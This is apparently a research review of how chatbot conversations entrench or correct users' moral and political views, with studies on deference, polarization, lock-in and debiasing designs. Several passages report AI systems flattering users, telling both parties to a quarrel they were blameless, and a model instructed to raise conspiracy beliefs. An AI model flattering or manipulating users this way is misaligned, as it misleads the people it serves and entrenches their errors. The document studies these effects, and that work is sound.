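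In the second study, 490 people judged a dilemma and then asked "AdviceAI" questions of their own. It gave half of them useful answers and the other half ridiculous ones. For example, it suggested daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates were not doing their share of a project. AdviceAI then gave everyone ordinary advice about the original dilemma. People who had seen the ridiculous answers trusted it much less, but its advice changed their judgements just as much. Selfish advice shifted answers by about 18 points in both groups.

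These results fit two explanations. Participants might have ignored the source because they were weighing the reasons for themselves, as Landes and colleagues think people should, or they might have accepted any recommendation that looked respectable. In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with plausible reasons, with no reasons, or with absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The advice without reasons restated the dilemma after the recommendation to keep the length similar.

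Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and that adding plausible reasons made no detectable difference. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people decide whether to defer to each piece of advice separately, checking only whether it seems good enough.

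A similar experiment on the bridge dilemma had much the same result. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that 70% of people approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it with an argument, and 77% when it gave no argument. When ChatGPT advised against pushing, 27% approved with an argument and 23% without one. Neither difference was significant, and the argument also made no significant difference when the advice was attributed to a human. In *Justification optional*, the journal version of the paper, they again found that people did not accept reasoned advice more readily. They suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a painful choice.

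The third study's evidence for deference has two weaknesses. The study used only selfish advice, which participants in the first study had rated an average of 39 out of 100 for quality, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Its "good" reasons may therefore have added little because people did not think they were very good. The version without reasons also reminded participants that the laptop could fetch $300. Someone who read this and thought $100 was too much to give up was responding to a reason she had supplied herself. Landes and colleagues' results cannot distinguish this kind of self-persuasion from deference.

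### What deference means for later correction

If a reason convinced the manager, someone can correct her by showing that the reason was bad. If she deferred to the chatbot, there is no argument to refute, and the obvious remedy is to discredit the chatbot. This may not work, since people in the potted-plant experiment followed advice from a source they had just seen produce nonsense. However, they saw the nonsense before they received the advice, and discovering it afterwards might affect them differently. The manager may also believe, like most of Krügel and colleagues' participants, that she would have reached the same conclusion alone. If so, news that the chatbot flatters everyone would seem irrelevant to her.

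On the other hand, a user who adopts a view by deference has few reasons of her own to keep it. Landes and colleagues did not test how long their effects lasted, but they suspect the effects were brief, as is usual when people form an opinion by a shortcut. The next piece of advice may also change such a view. In a dissertation on moral advice, Wolff had people make a decision, read advice from an AI or a human, and decide again. They changed their decisions much more often when the advice opposed their first choice, and AI and human advisers had similar effects. A deferential user could therefore abandon a sound view as readily as a mistaken one.

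The danger is probably greatest once she has to justify herself. If her director asks why she kept quiet, she will have to find reasons other than the chatbot's advice. Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that those reasons could sustain her view even after she learns that the advice was bad. A judgement she took from the chatbot may therefore be easy to correct that evening but much harder a month later, when she has explained it to several people. This prediction combines separate experiments, none of which followed people through the whole sequence.

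### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The best evidence that talking to an AI can correct people comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence chosen for that person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still down by about that much two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered fell too.

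A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so many people still believed the theory to some degree. The exact figure is also in some doubt. The journal *Science* later published an expression of concern, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and problems with the public dataset made some of the published values hard to reproduce.

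If the result holds even approximately, it contrasts sharply with the firefighter experiments. Like the students in those experiments, the believers had just written down their reasons, and they had presumably held their theories for longer. Yet the conversation with the chatbot shifted their views, whereas the students in the first firefighter experiment barely changed their minds. The most likely reason is that the debriefing only withdrew the students' evidence, while the chatbot responded to the believers' explanations.

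Research on misinformation supports this reading. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* distinguishes retractions, which only state that a claim was wrong, from refutations, which offer another explanation in its place. Refutations work better, and detailed ones appear to work better than short ones. Even so, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

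Costello, Pennycook, Rand and several others later tested whether AI could also strengthen conspiracy beliefs, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). About 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. A corrective conversation then reversed the beliefs the model had just created.

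This is the closest available test of whether one conversation with an AI can undo another, and the result is encouraging. But the beliefs were new, and participants had started out unsure. They had not yet defended the theory to friends or based a decision on it.

### From false beliefs to mistaken moral views

These methods should help with a moral view that depends on a false claim. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied theories that have fed prejudice against Jews for centuries, so correcting them matters morally as well as factually. A conversation could correct the manager's belief in the supposed convention about reporting errors and also answer the explanation she built on it. For example, it could point out that a firm can avoid overwhelming anyone with notices by reporting only the errors that affect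 a client's decisions.

She might accept all this and still think that loyalty matters more than candour. No document can refute that ranking the way an engineering report can refute a story about a collapsed building. A chatbot could offer her counterexamples or describe the client's point of view, but the conspiracy experiments do not show how well these would work.

In the experiment that induced conspiracy beliefs, instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading them. That safeguard would be weaker on moral questions, because a one-sided selection of true statements can support a bad view.

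Corrections are also harder to identify for moral judgements than for factual beliefs. Researchers who talk someone out of a conspiracy theory can usually check which side the evidence favours. If a second chatbot moves the manager from 90% certain back to 60%, it may have corrected her, or she may just be agreeing with whichever chatbot she talked to last. The chatbot in Hong Kong used the same technique to move people towards severity and towards leniency, and it was presumably not correcting them both times.

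Teng, Landes, Krügel and their respective colleagues did not try to correct the moral judgements they had changed. Wolff's experiment comes closer to testing correction because it gave people advice that conflicted with their earlier decision, but they had not reached that decision by reasoning with a chatbot.

A direct test could have participants discuss a moral decision with a chatbot that supplied one false but important fact. Half of them would also explain to the chatbot why the decision was right. A week later, the researchers would reveal the error, either in a single sentence or in a conversation that addressed each person's own reasons. A control group would discuss the same decision without hearing the false fact, providing a rough baseline for what the others should conclude after the correction. If participants who had explained the decision still approved of it more than the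 control group did, their judgement would have persisted after the evidence for it was withdrawn. The researchers could measure the size of this effect without first settling whether the decision was right.

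## Whether AI conversations push users apart or together

Talking to a chatbot could entrench a mistake whether it pushes the manager and the client apart or together. If each of them describes the wrong figure to a chatbot, they could end up disagreeing more, each with a better case against the other. They could also end up agreeing, because the same model advised them both.

### Three meanings of polarization

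Researchers use "polarization" for at least three changes: people's views become more extreme, the gap between two camps widens, or the camps become more hostile to each other, which political scientists call affective polarization. One can happen without the others. If everyone at the manager's firm moves from mildly to strongly favouring disclosure, their views become more extreme but no gap opens. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues add that people can remain hostile even when their opinions differ only slightly.

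In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments from the largest political forum on Reddit. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments seem to have become more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average shift was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. But the comments also seem to have become less toxic and hostile.

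Wang and colleagues found that comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. This reinforced views when the two writers were on the same side and softened disagreement when they were not, and the first effect was stronger. However, the researchers could only estimate which comments involved AI. They measured political slant by comparing the wording with speeches in Congress, which captures what people posted but not what they believed, and a chatbot may have phrased the posts.

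Chatbots can also bring opposing political views closer together. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which people spent six minutes discussing a divisive political issue with a version of GPT-4o designed to reduce polarization. Their views became less polarized, and a weaker effect remained a month later, though only some participants were affected. Hostility fell only modestly.

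### The same evidence, judged differently

A chatbot could give the manager and her client identical information and still drive them apart if each trusted only the parts that suited them. This could result from biased assimilation, in which people judge evidence for their own view to be stronger than equally good evidence against it. The best-known demonstration is the capital punishment study mentioned earlier, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979).

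The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 24 firm supporters of capital punishment and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that a preference for one method could not explain the results. Students saw each study's result first, then its details, then some criticisms and replies to them.

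On a scale from −8 to 8 for how well each study was conducted, supporters gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. A likely reason is that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and look harder for ways to refute them, as Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. A chatbot would make that search easier, since the client could paste in any study he disliked and ask only for its flaws.

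Lord and colleagues also concluded that the mixed evidence had polarized the students. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. But both groups had reported moving in the direction of each result just after seeing it, before they saw the details and criticisms.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people. They found much the same bias in the ratings, and participants reported larger shifts in the same directions. They argue that the original conclusion still does not follow, because every student in 1979 read mixed evidence and there was no comparison group. Their own randomized comparison, described earlier, did not support it. Other researchers had repeated the study and measured attitudes before and after participants read the evidence. None of them found that attitudes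 polarized, so people can evidently rate a study as poor and still learn from it.

Biased assimilation is therefore well established, but it does not usually drive people apart. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao similarly found that mixed evidence made some moderate people more extreme, but infrequently. Others who seemed to become more extreme had only moved from no opinion to a moderate one. Their data also suggested that thinking about the subject caused these changes, with or without new evidence. If so, an AI chat containing no facts could have the same effect.

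### Talking to people who agree

Discussion among like-minded people tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. This can happen on moral subjects such as race. In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high school students by how racially prejudiced they were and had them discuss racial questions with others like themselves. Each group moved towards its own extreme, which widened the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups.

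The classic explanations for group polarization are that members hear new arguments for their side and that they compare themselves with the others and don't want to seem less committed. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports two studies that support the idea that stating an opinion repeatedly also accounts for part of the shift.

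An agreeable chatbot could reproduce much of this for a lone user. It supplies arguments for her side, and an hour of chat gives her many chances to restate her view. Comparison with others should matter less, since she has no need to appear loyal to a chatbot. But these experiments used groups of people, so they do not show how far one user's views would shift.

### Mirroring and steering

Whether chatbots divide users depends on whether they reinforce each user's existing view or steer everyone towards the same one. Suppose 100 people are considering the claim that it is permissible to correct an error without telling the client. Sixty give the claim a probability of 0.6, and 40 give it 0.4. A chatbot that reinforces existing views raises the first group's probability to 0.9 and lowers the second group's to 0.1. A chatbot that steers everyone towards the claim raises both groups' probabilities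 to 0.9.

| | 60 users | 40 users | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| After mirroring | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| After steering | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |

The average alone would hide most of the effect of mirroring, because it rises by just 0.06 while every user moves by 0.3. (In the earlier example of 100 managers, the average did not move at all, because people voiced each view in proportion to their belief in it.) A researcher who looked only at the gap between users would count steering as a success, even if the claim was wrong. Users cannot tell mirroring from steering either, because someone who began at 0.6 goes to 0.9 in both cases, and her conversation might read exactly the same.

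Real chatbots may push some users apart and others together. Rathje and colleagues found that validating chatbots made political views more extreme, as mirroring users' views would, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. On Reddit, users who were clearly on one side moved further towards it, while those near the centre moved slightly to the left.

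The largest experiment on this question used chatbots that were told to do little more than act as a discussion partner. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, either about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. They compared the results with earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after the chats as it had after the polls. This is consistent with the chatbots steering users in a common direction to some extent, though perhaps towards better-informed views.

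People's opinions also spread out slightly after the chats. The standard deviation rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in deliberative polls. Those polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on average, while the chats left the gap between them almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views do, but they did not test this. The evidence that the chats caused the extra spread is weak, because the difference from the travel group could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

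The proposals included giving every adult $1,000 a month and ending the use of fossil fuels for electricity. People's moral views surely affect their support for such proposals, but the experiment measured that support, not judgements about right and wrong.

A chatbot could also contradict users' expectations about who agrees with whom, without pushing them apart or together. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested this with chatbots that represented either an ally who disagreed with the participant or an opponent who agreed.

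### AI between people who disagree

In the experiments described so far, each user talked to a chatbot alone, but AI can also assist conversations between people. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online chat and had an AI assistant suggest more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The suggestions led people to rate the conversation more highly and made them more willing to respect the other side's right to its view, but did not change their opinions on gun control.

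The Habermas Machine is an AI system that writes statements intended to win the support of a divided group. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it in Britain, mostly with groups of five. Members privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked them and criticised the winner, and the system then wrote revised versions.

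In a study by Tessler and colleagues, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their own positions moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous grew from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups that read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

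The convergence may have little to do with AI. An exploratory analysis found a similar effect when groups preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the convergence came from having a mediator consult each person privately and propose a compromise. The machine also did not seem to impose a slant of its own. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. But groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side were not clearly more likely to move that way.

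Prisons and asylum are moral subjects, so this experiment comes closer to measuring moral views than most political experiments. But participants rated their agreement with a position, and the reported results do not show whether they became more certain or reasoned better. The machine also does not check facts. If five of the manager's colleagues discussed her case and all wrongly believed that the client lost nothing, the machine could help them agree on a well-written statement that she did no harm. Opinion was more likely to move towards a group's initial majority than away from it, although the revised statements gave minority views slightly more weight than their share of the group warranted.

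Some of the same researchers later discussed what such agreement means in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They explain that "common ground" consists of claims people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A good statement could even set out what the group disagrees about. They warn that a system designed to win approval from much larger groups might produce bland statements, and that people could misstate their opinions to pull the result their way.

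Others object to consensus as a goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. This is a strong objection for someone worried about entrenchment, because a colleague who still disagrees might be the one who suggests phoning the client.

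### AI teammates in a moral discussion

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) measured moral choices by asking 217 students how a driverless car should behave if it could save ten pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. The students chose whether it should swerve, stay on course or decide at random, discussed the question for ten minutes in groups of three, and then chose again. Some groups were all human. In others, GPT-5 secretly took one place and acted as either a supportive or a contrarian teammate. Most participants did not realise they had been talking to an AI.

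Overall, 20.5% of participants changed their choice. After adjusting for other factors, the estimated chance of changing was 30% with the contrarian AI, 21% with the supportive one and 17% in all-human groups, but these differences could have been due to chance. People's initial choices predicted change much better. The AI teammates did affect the discussion. With a supportive AI, 86% of people's claims came with reasons or qualifications, compared with 76% in all-human groups. Both kinds of AI also narrowed the range of moral themes discussed, which might mean that groups focused better or that they settled too early.

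A supportive AI teammate can improve how people argue, at least by this measure, without clearly changing what they choose. The experiment doesn't show whether people end up closer together, because the analysis recorded whether each person changed their choice, not whether group members came to agree. The groups with an AI also had one fewer person than the all-human groups, which could explain any difference between them.

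### Agreement on a shared error

When users are divided, their disagreement is at least a sign that something may be wrong. If mirroring has left 60 users at 0.9 and 40 at 0.1, anyone who raises the subject at work will soon meet someone who disagrees and has reasons. If steering has taken all 100 to 0.9, nobody is left to object, and the agreement looks like confirmation. Events may eventually expose a factual mistake, but a moral mistake may never produce a failed prediction, so disagreement is one of the few signs people get that they have made one.

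Agreement is good evidence only when people reach it independently. Suppose the manager is undecided and asks three colleagues, each of whom is right about such questions 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all approve of her silence, her odds that it was permissible become (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If all three are repeating the verdict of one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, she has effectively heard one opinion, and her confidence should be only 70%. Having the colleagues use different chatbots may not solve this, because Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models they tested, each from a different company, changed people's policy views in very similar ways.

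Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that training could make the problem worse over time. Models learn from what people write, influence people's opinions, and then learn from those opinions. A user who hears a model repeat her own view mistakes this for independent support and becomes more confident, and the next model learns from her increased confidence. The paper calls the result lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

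Their mathematical model has *N* members, of which one is an AI and the rest are users. Each user repeatedly observes some unknown quantity with random error, and combines those observations with the AI's latest estimate. The AI bases its estimate on the users' latest beliefs. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated precision at face value, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. The group is certain to miss the truth if

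(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 cross the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 is 1. Above this threshold, the same evidence gains weight each time it goes round the loop, so early errors grow faster than new observations can correct them.

The theorem does not specify how far from the truth the group will end up. It also assumes that trust stays the same as the group grows, whereas Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to trust each source less in a larger group. The users in the model never talk to each other, and they estimate something they can observe. Nobody can directly observe whether keeping quiet is permissible, so the result applies most directly to the factual beliefs behind a moral view.

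Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. Each held an opinion on a contested question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's opinions. On all four questions, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one question, two opposing clusters merged into a single extreme one, so the group polarized in the sense of becoming more extreme, even though it became less divided. No people took part, however, and language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

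Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined the concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages from about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models. The variety of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after new versions of the models arrived. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, the results on all six measures went in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. The data also show which moral subjects people raised, not what they thought about them, so a fall in variety does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

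Fitting a chatbot to each user would leave the loop in place. Qiu and colleagues argue that it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. The manager and her client would then be more likely to keep disagreeing, and each would have at least one person to tell them they were wrong.

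## Design features that could reduce entrenchment

A tool could protect the manager even when nobody else is there to tell her she was wrong. But giving the chatbot a cooler tone or labelling it as an AI made no clear difference to how much its endorsement influenced people, and disagreeing with them did not reliably make them less certain. More promising designs change which facts a user checks, which reasons she considers and how the AI selects what it shows her.

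### Before the user commits herself

A tool could ask what happened before asking who was right. It might ask the manager which version of the forecast the client received, whether anyone used the wrong figure, and how she knows. She believes the client lost nothing, but in answering the last question she would realize that she has never checked. She would find this out while she was still only 60% certain.

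The evidence for this order is indirect, since it rests on Stanley and colleagues' suspicion that people find it hard to abandon a position once they have stated it. The drawback is easier to see, because a user who wants reassurance must answer several questions before she gets any, and she can switch to another chatbot instead.

The tool could also hide her verdict from the model that supplies the considerations. One model would turn her account into a neutral summary, such as "a consultant corrected a figure in a forecast without telling the client". A second model would receive only the summary and list what bears on the case, so it could not choose points to fit her verdict.

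It should not be told which person is asking either. When two people in a quarrel each described it separately, models have often told both that they were not at fault, so a model can favour a user even if she never says that she was right. Even then, the summary would rest on the manager's account, in which the client overreacts and the colleague has a probation to pass. The first model could ask what the client would add, though the manager might not know. Hiding her view also has a drawback, since she knows her client and her opinion may reflect things she did not think to write down.

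The tool could record her confidence at the start and show her at the end how it changed. If it went from 60% to 90%, she can ask what she learned about the client in between. No experiment described so far has tested this as a remedy, and it is in tension with the advice to delay the verdict, because writing down a position may commit her to it. A reasonable compromise is to have her enter a number privately, without giving reasons, and to keep it from the chatbot. The tool could also ask her to predict which way the conversation will move her. By the martingale test, if she is sure the conversation will reassure her, that reassurance should not raise her confidence.

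### Asking for the other side

Once the user is reasoning, the best-studied remedy is to have her consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the opposite* (1984), on the bias that two of them had earlier demonstrated with studies of capital punishment. They told some participants to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did. They found the same in a second experiment, in which people tested an impression of someone's personality.

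Most people presumably think they are being fair already, so an appeal to fairness gives them nothing to do, while the other instruction gives them a specific comparison to make. A chatbot could ask the manager whether she would accept her own reasons from a client who had quietly corrected an invoice. In both experiments, materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also helped, without any instruction, so a tool might achieve something similar through what it displays.

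The alternative a user considers does not have to be the opposite of their conclusion. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that thinking through any plausible alternative outcome leads people to imagine several others, which reduces bias. They studied predictions, but the idea suits moral problems, which rarely offer only two options. The manager, for example, could have told the client about the error without naming her colleague. A tool could ask her to consider this option without telling her that she was wrong.

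Another version of the remedy asks people to list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same materials about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant. Half of them read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed theirs. All the students then predicted what a judge had awarded and had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees increasing every five minutes.

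Without the list, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, two of the researchers had told disputants about the bias, which changed nothing. The disputants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

A later study suggests this success may not extend to moral judgements. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave an updated version of the case to 468 law students acting as lawyers for one side. The students predicted the judge's award and said what settlement they would consider fair, whatever the judge had decided.

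| Gap between the two sides | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

(A positive gap means that the plaintiff's lawyers gave the higher figure.)

Listing weaknesses in their own case removed the bias from the students' predictions but barely changed their judgements of fairness. A computer had assigned the sides at random, so a student's side was no reason to think a higher or lower sum fair. The difference in fairness judgements was therefore a bias, and it remained even after the students had written down sensible objections to their own case. Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study that failed to reproduce the original benefit with practising lawyers and their real cases. The researchers suspected that people with more invested in the outcome resist the remedy.

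The manager might likewise list three weaknesses in her case, correctly predict that the client would be angry, and still feel that she had done right by him. One way around this would be to ask her first to predict, for example, how a panel of people who had worked on both sides of consulting contracts would judge her. If the law students are a guide, listing weaknesses would make that prediction less biased. She could still reject the panel's view, but she would know she was doing so. This suggestion is based on the results, but no experiment has tested it.

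Designers also have to decide how many weaknesses a tool should ask for. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been likely once one knows it happened. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know who had won gave each side about a 48% chance, while those who knew said they would have given the winner 58%. Students who knew the result and had to think of two ways the other side could have won said 54%, which was not a clear improvement, but those who had to think of ten said 68%. They found it hard to think of ten and seem to have concluded that the other side never had much of a chance.

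In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, the backfire disappeared when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. But these experiments were small, with 56 and 79 students in the two about the war, and the idea behind them is in serious doubt. That idea comes from the experiment, described earlier, on recalling six or twelve assertive acts. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) repeated that experiment with 661 people and found no evidence of its effect on how assertive they thought they were. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that the selective publication of positive results can explain all 200 significant findings in a meta-analysis of such effects.

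This also weakens the earlier suggestion that a person's struggle to find more reasons naturally limits her confidence, and that a chatbot removes this limit by supplying the reasons. Asking for only two or three weaknesses is an easy precaution even if the backfire turns out not to be real. Having a chatbot write the list would avoid the difficulty altogether, but the manager would then only have to read it.

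### Broader answers and fairer selection

Changing what users receive helps more than asking them to correct their own searches. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how the wording of a search affects beliefs. People who thought caffeine was healthy tended to search for its benefits. Their results reflected the question, and their beliefs changed less than they would have with broader results. About one in ten or fewer said they were trying to confirm their beliefs, and the pattern remained when the researchers excluded them.

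Chatbots caused the same problem. People who read ChatGPT's answer about the benefits of something ended up with different beliefs from those who read its answer about the risks, even though the answers included the opposing view. Briefly mentioning the opposing view at the end of a one-sided reply is therefore weak protection.

Leung and Urminsky tested two remedies that relied on the user. Making a second search did not weaken the link between people's beliefs before and after. Asking them to imagine how their beliefs might differ with the opposite search term helped if they did so before searching. It roughly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from about 1.7 points to 0.9.

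In one study, the researchers then varied the answers given to 793 people, who each wrote their own question about age and mental ability. One chatbot gave the most relevant answer in about 250 words, while another covered several perspectives at the same length. People who received the broader answer were afterwards more positive about how mental ability changes with age (3.98 against 3.40), and rated that answer as no less useful or relevant. A company has less reason to resist a change that users do not mind.

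The result shows that broader answers change beliefs, but not that they make beliefs more accurate. The manager's question also threatens her view of her own conduct, unlike questions about caffeine and ageing. She might type "is it normal to fix a small error without bothering the client?" A broad answer would include what clients say about such errors as well as what consultants do, but she could still skip to the paragraph she wanted.

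A stricter design would choose considerations without regard to the user's view. In the number puzzle, random examples that obeyed the rule helped people discover it far more often than examples chosen to suit their guess. No complete set of moral considerations exists to sample from at random. The nearest equivalent is for a model to write its list from the neutral summary before it receives any information about the user, and for the tool to show the whole list. The developer would still influence what counts as one consideration and how many each side gets, and five points for each side would be misleading if four of the five on one side were poor.

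### An opponent with a fixed position

CONSIDER goes further than a balanced list by giving the user someone to disagree with. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues base it on John Stuart Mill's argument for hearing opponents out, which is that they may be right or partly right, and that even if they are wrong, answering them helps a person understand her own view. The tool aims to help users clarify their values, so moving towards the middle does not count as a success.

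A session has five stages. The user picks a topic from a list of divisive issues, such as abortion or war, and narrows it to something concrete. An AI agent then asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to confirm or correct. A separate agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, which lists the opponent's core values, commitments they would not give up, specific claims, and main reason for rejecting her view. Next, a disagreement agent argues from this profile, asks questions, and tries to find out whether the dispute is about facts or about which values come first. Finally, other models analyse the transcript and show her where the two sides agreed, which moral concerns came up, and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

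The separate agent is meant to keep the opposing position from drifting. A single model inventing objections during the conversation might soften them to suit the user, or just turn the user's own phrases around. A written profile gives the agent a fixed position to argue from. This is a sensible way to address the problem of a chatbot that raises a serious objection and drops it after one reply.

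However, the opponent is still built from the user's view. The disconfirming examples in the number puzzle were built in a similar way, and they lowered people's confidence without clearly helping them find the rule. In the second stage, the user also gives her reasons before hearing any others, which is how self-persuasion starts. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues consider this stage useful because someone who has not worked out what she believes will struggle to learn from a challenge. But they worry that, over repeated sessions, users might adopt the system's wording of their values as their own. The confirmation step is a partial safeguard, though people in the Swedish surveys with secretly altered answers often approved statements they had never made.

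Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and identified several risks in their discussion. One is the "entrenchment paradox", in which hearing opposing arguments strengthens a user's convictions. This is most likely when she feels the challenge is an attack on who she is. Another is that users try to win the argument. An AI that never concedes may encourage this, while one that concedes too easily doesn't really challenge them. The experts also listed distress, a narrow range of opposing views, and people coming to prefer arguing with software to arguing with each other.

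The closing analysis could increase the first of these risks. A user who receives a high mark for humility has been told that she argued well, and the experiments with fake feedback suggest that hearing this can make people more confident in their view. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not tested whether CONSIDER causes entrenchment, reflection or neither.

The prototype also cannot look anything up, and it is instructed to be curious about a user's factual claims without necessarily disputing them. If the manager falsely said that her client never used the figure, it would probably argue about candour and leave the false claim unchallenged.

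### Two AIs arguing in front of the user

Debate shows the user both sides and gives each an advocate with a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. The 68 participants, recruited through an online panel, judged whether specific claims were true. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones.

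Each judge first recorded an answer and their confidence in it. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In others, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Among sceptical judges alone, debate's advantage over the adviser could have been due to chance.

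In the published figures, judges corrected about 45% of their initially wrong answers after a debate and about 46% after hearing the single adviser, who picked a side at random. They abandoned about 15% of their initially right answers after a debate, compared with 31% after hearing the adviser. Debate's advantage therefore came from helping judges keep their right answers, since it led them to correct no more of their mistakes than the adviser did.

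For a user who is mistaken, a debate is much better than an adviser that always agrees, but worse than one that correctly opposes her. When the single adviser defended a judge's wrong answer, only 19% of judges corrected it, compared with 75% when it argued against the wrong answer. The paper says that disagreement frequently triggers resistance, but this is hard to square with the 75% figure, or with the half of judges who gave up a right answer when the adviser opposed it. Since users don't know in advance whether they are mistaken, debate is the safer choice.

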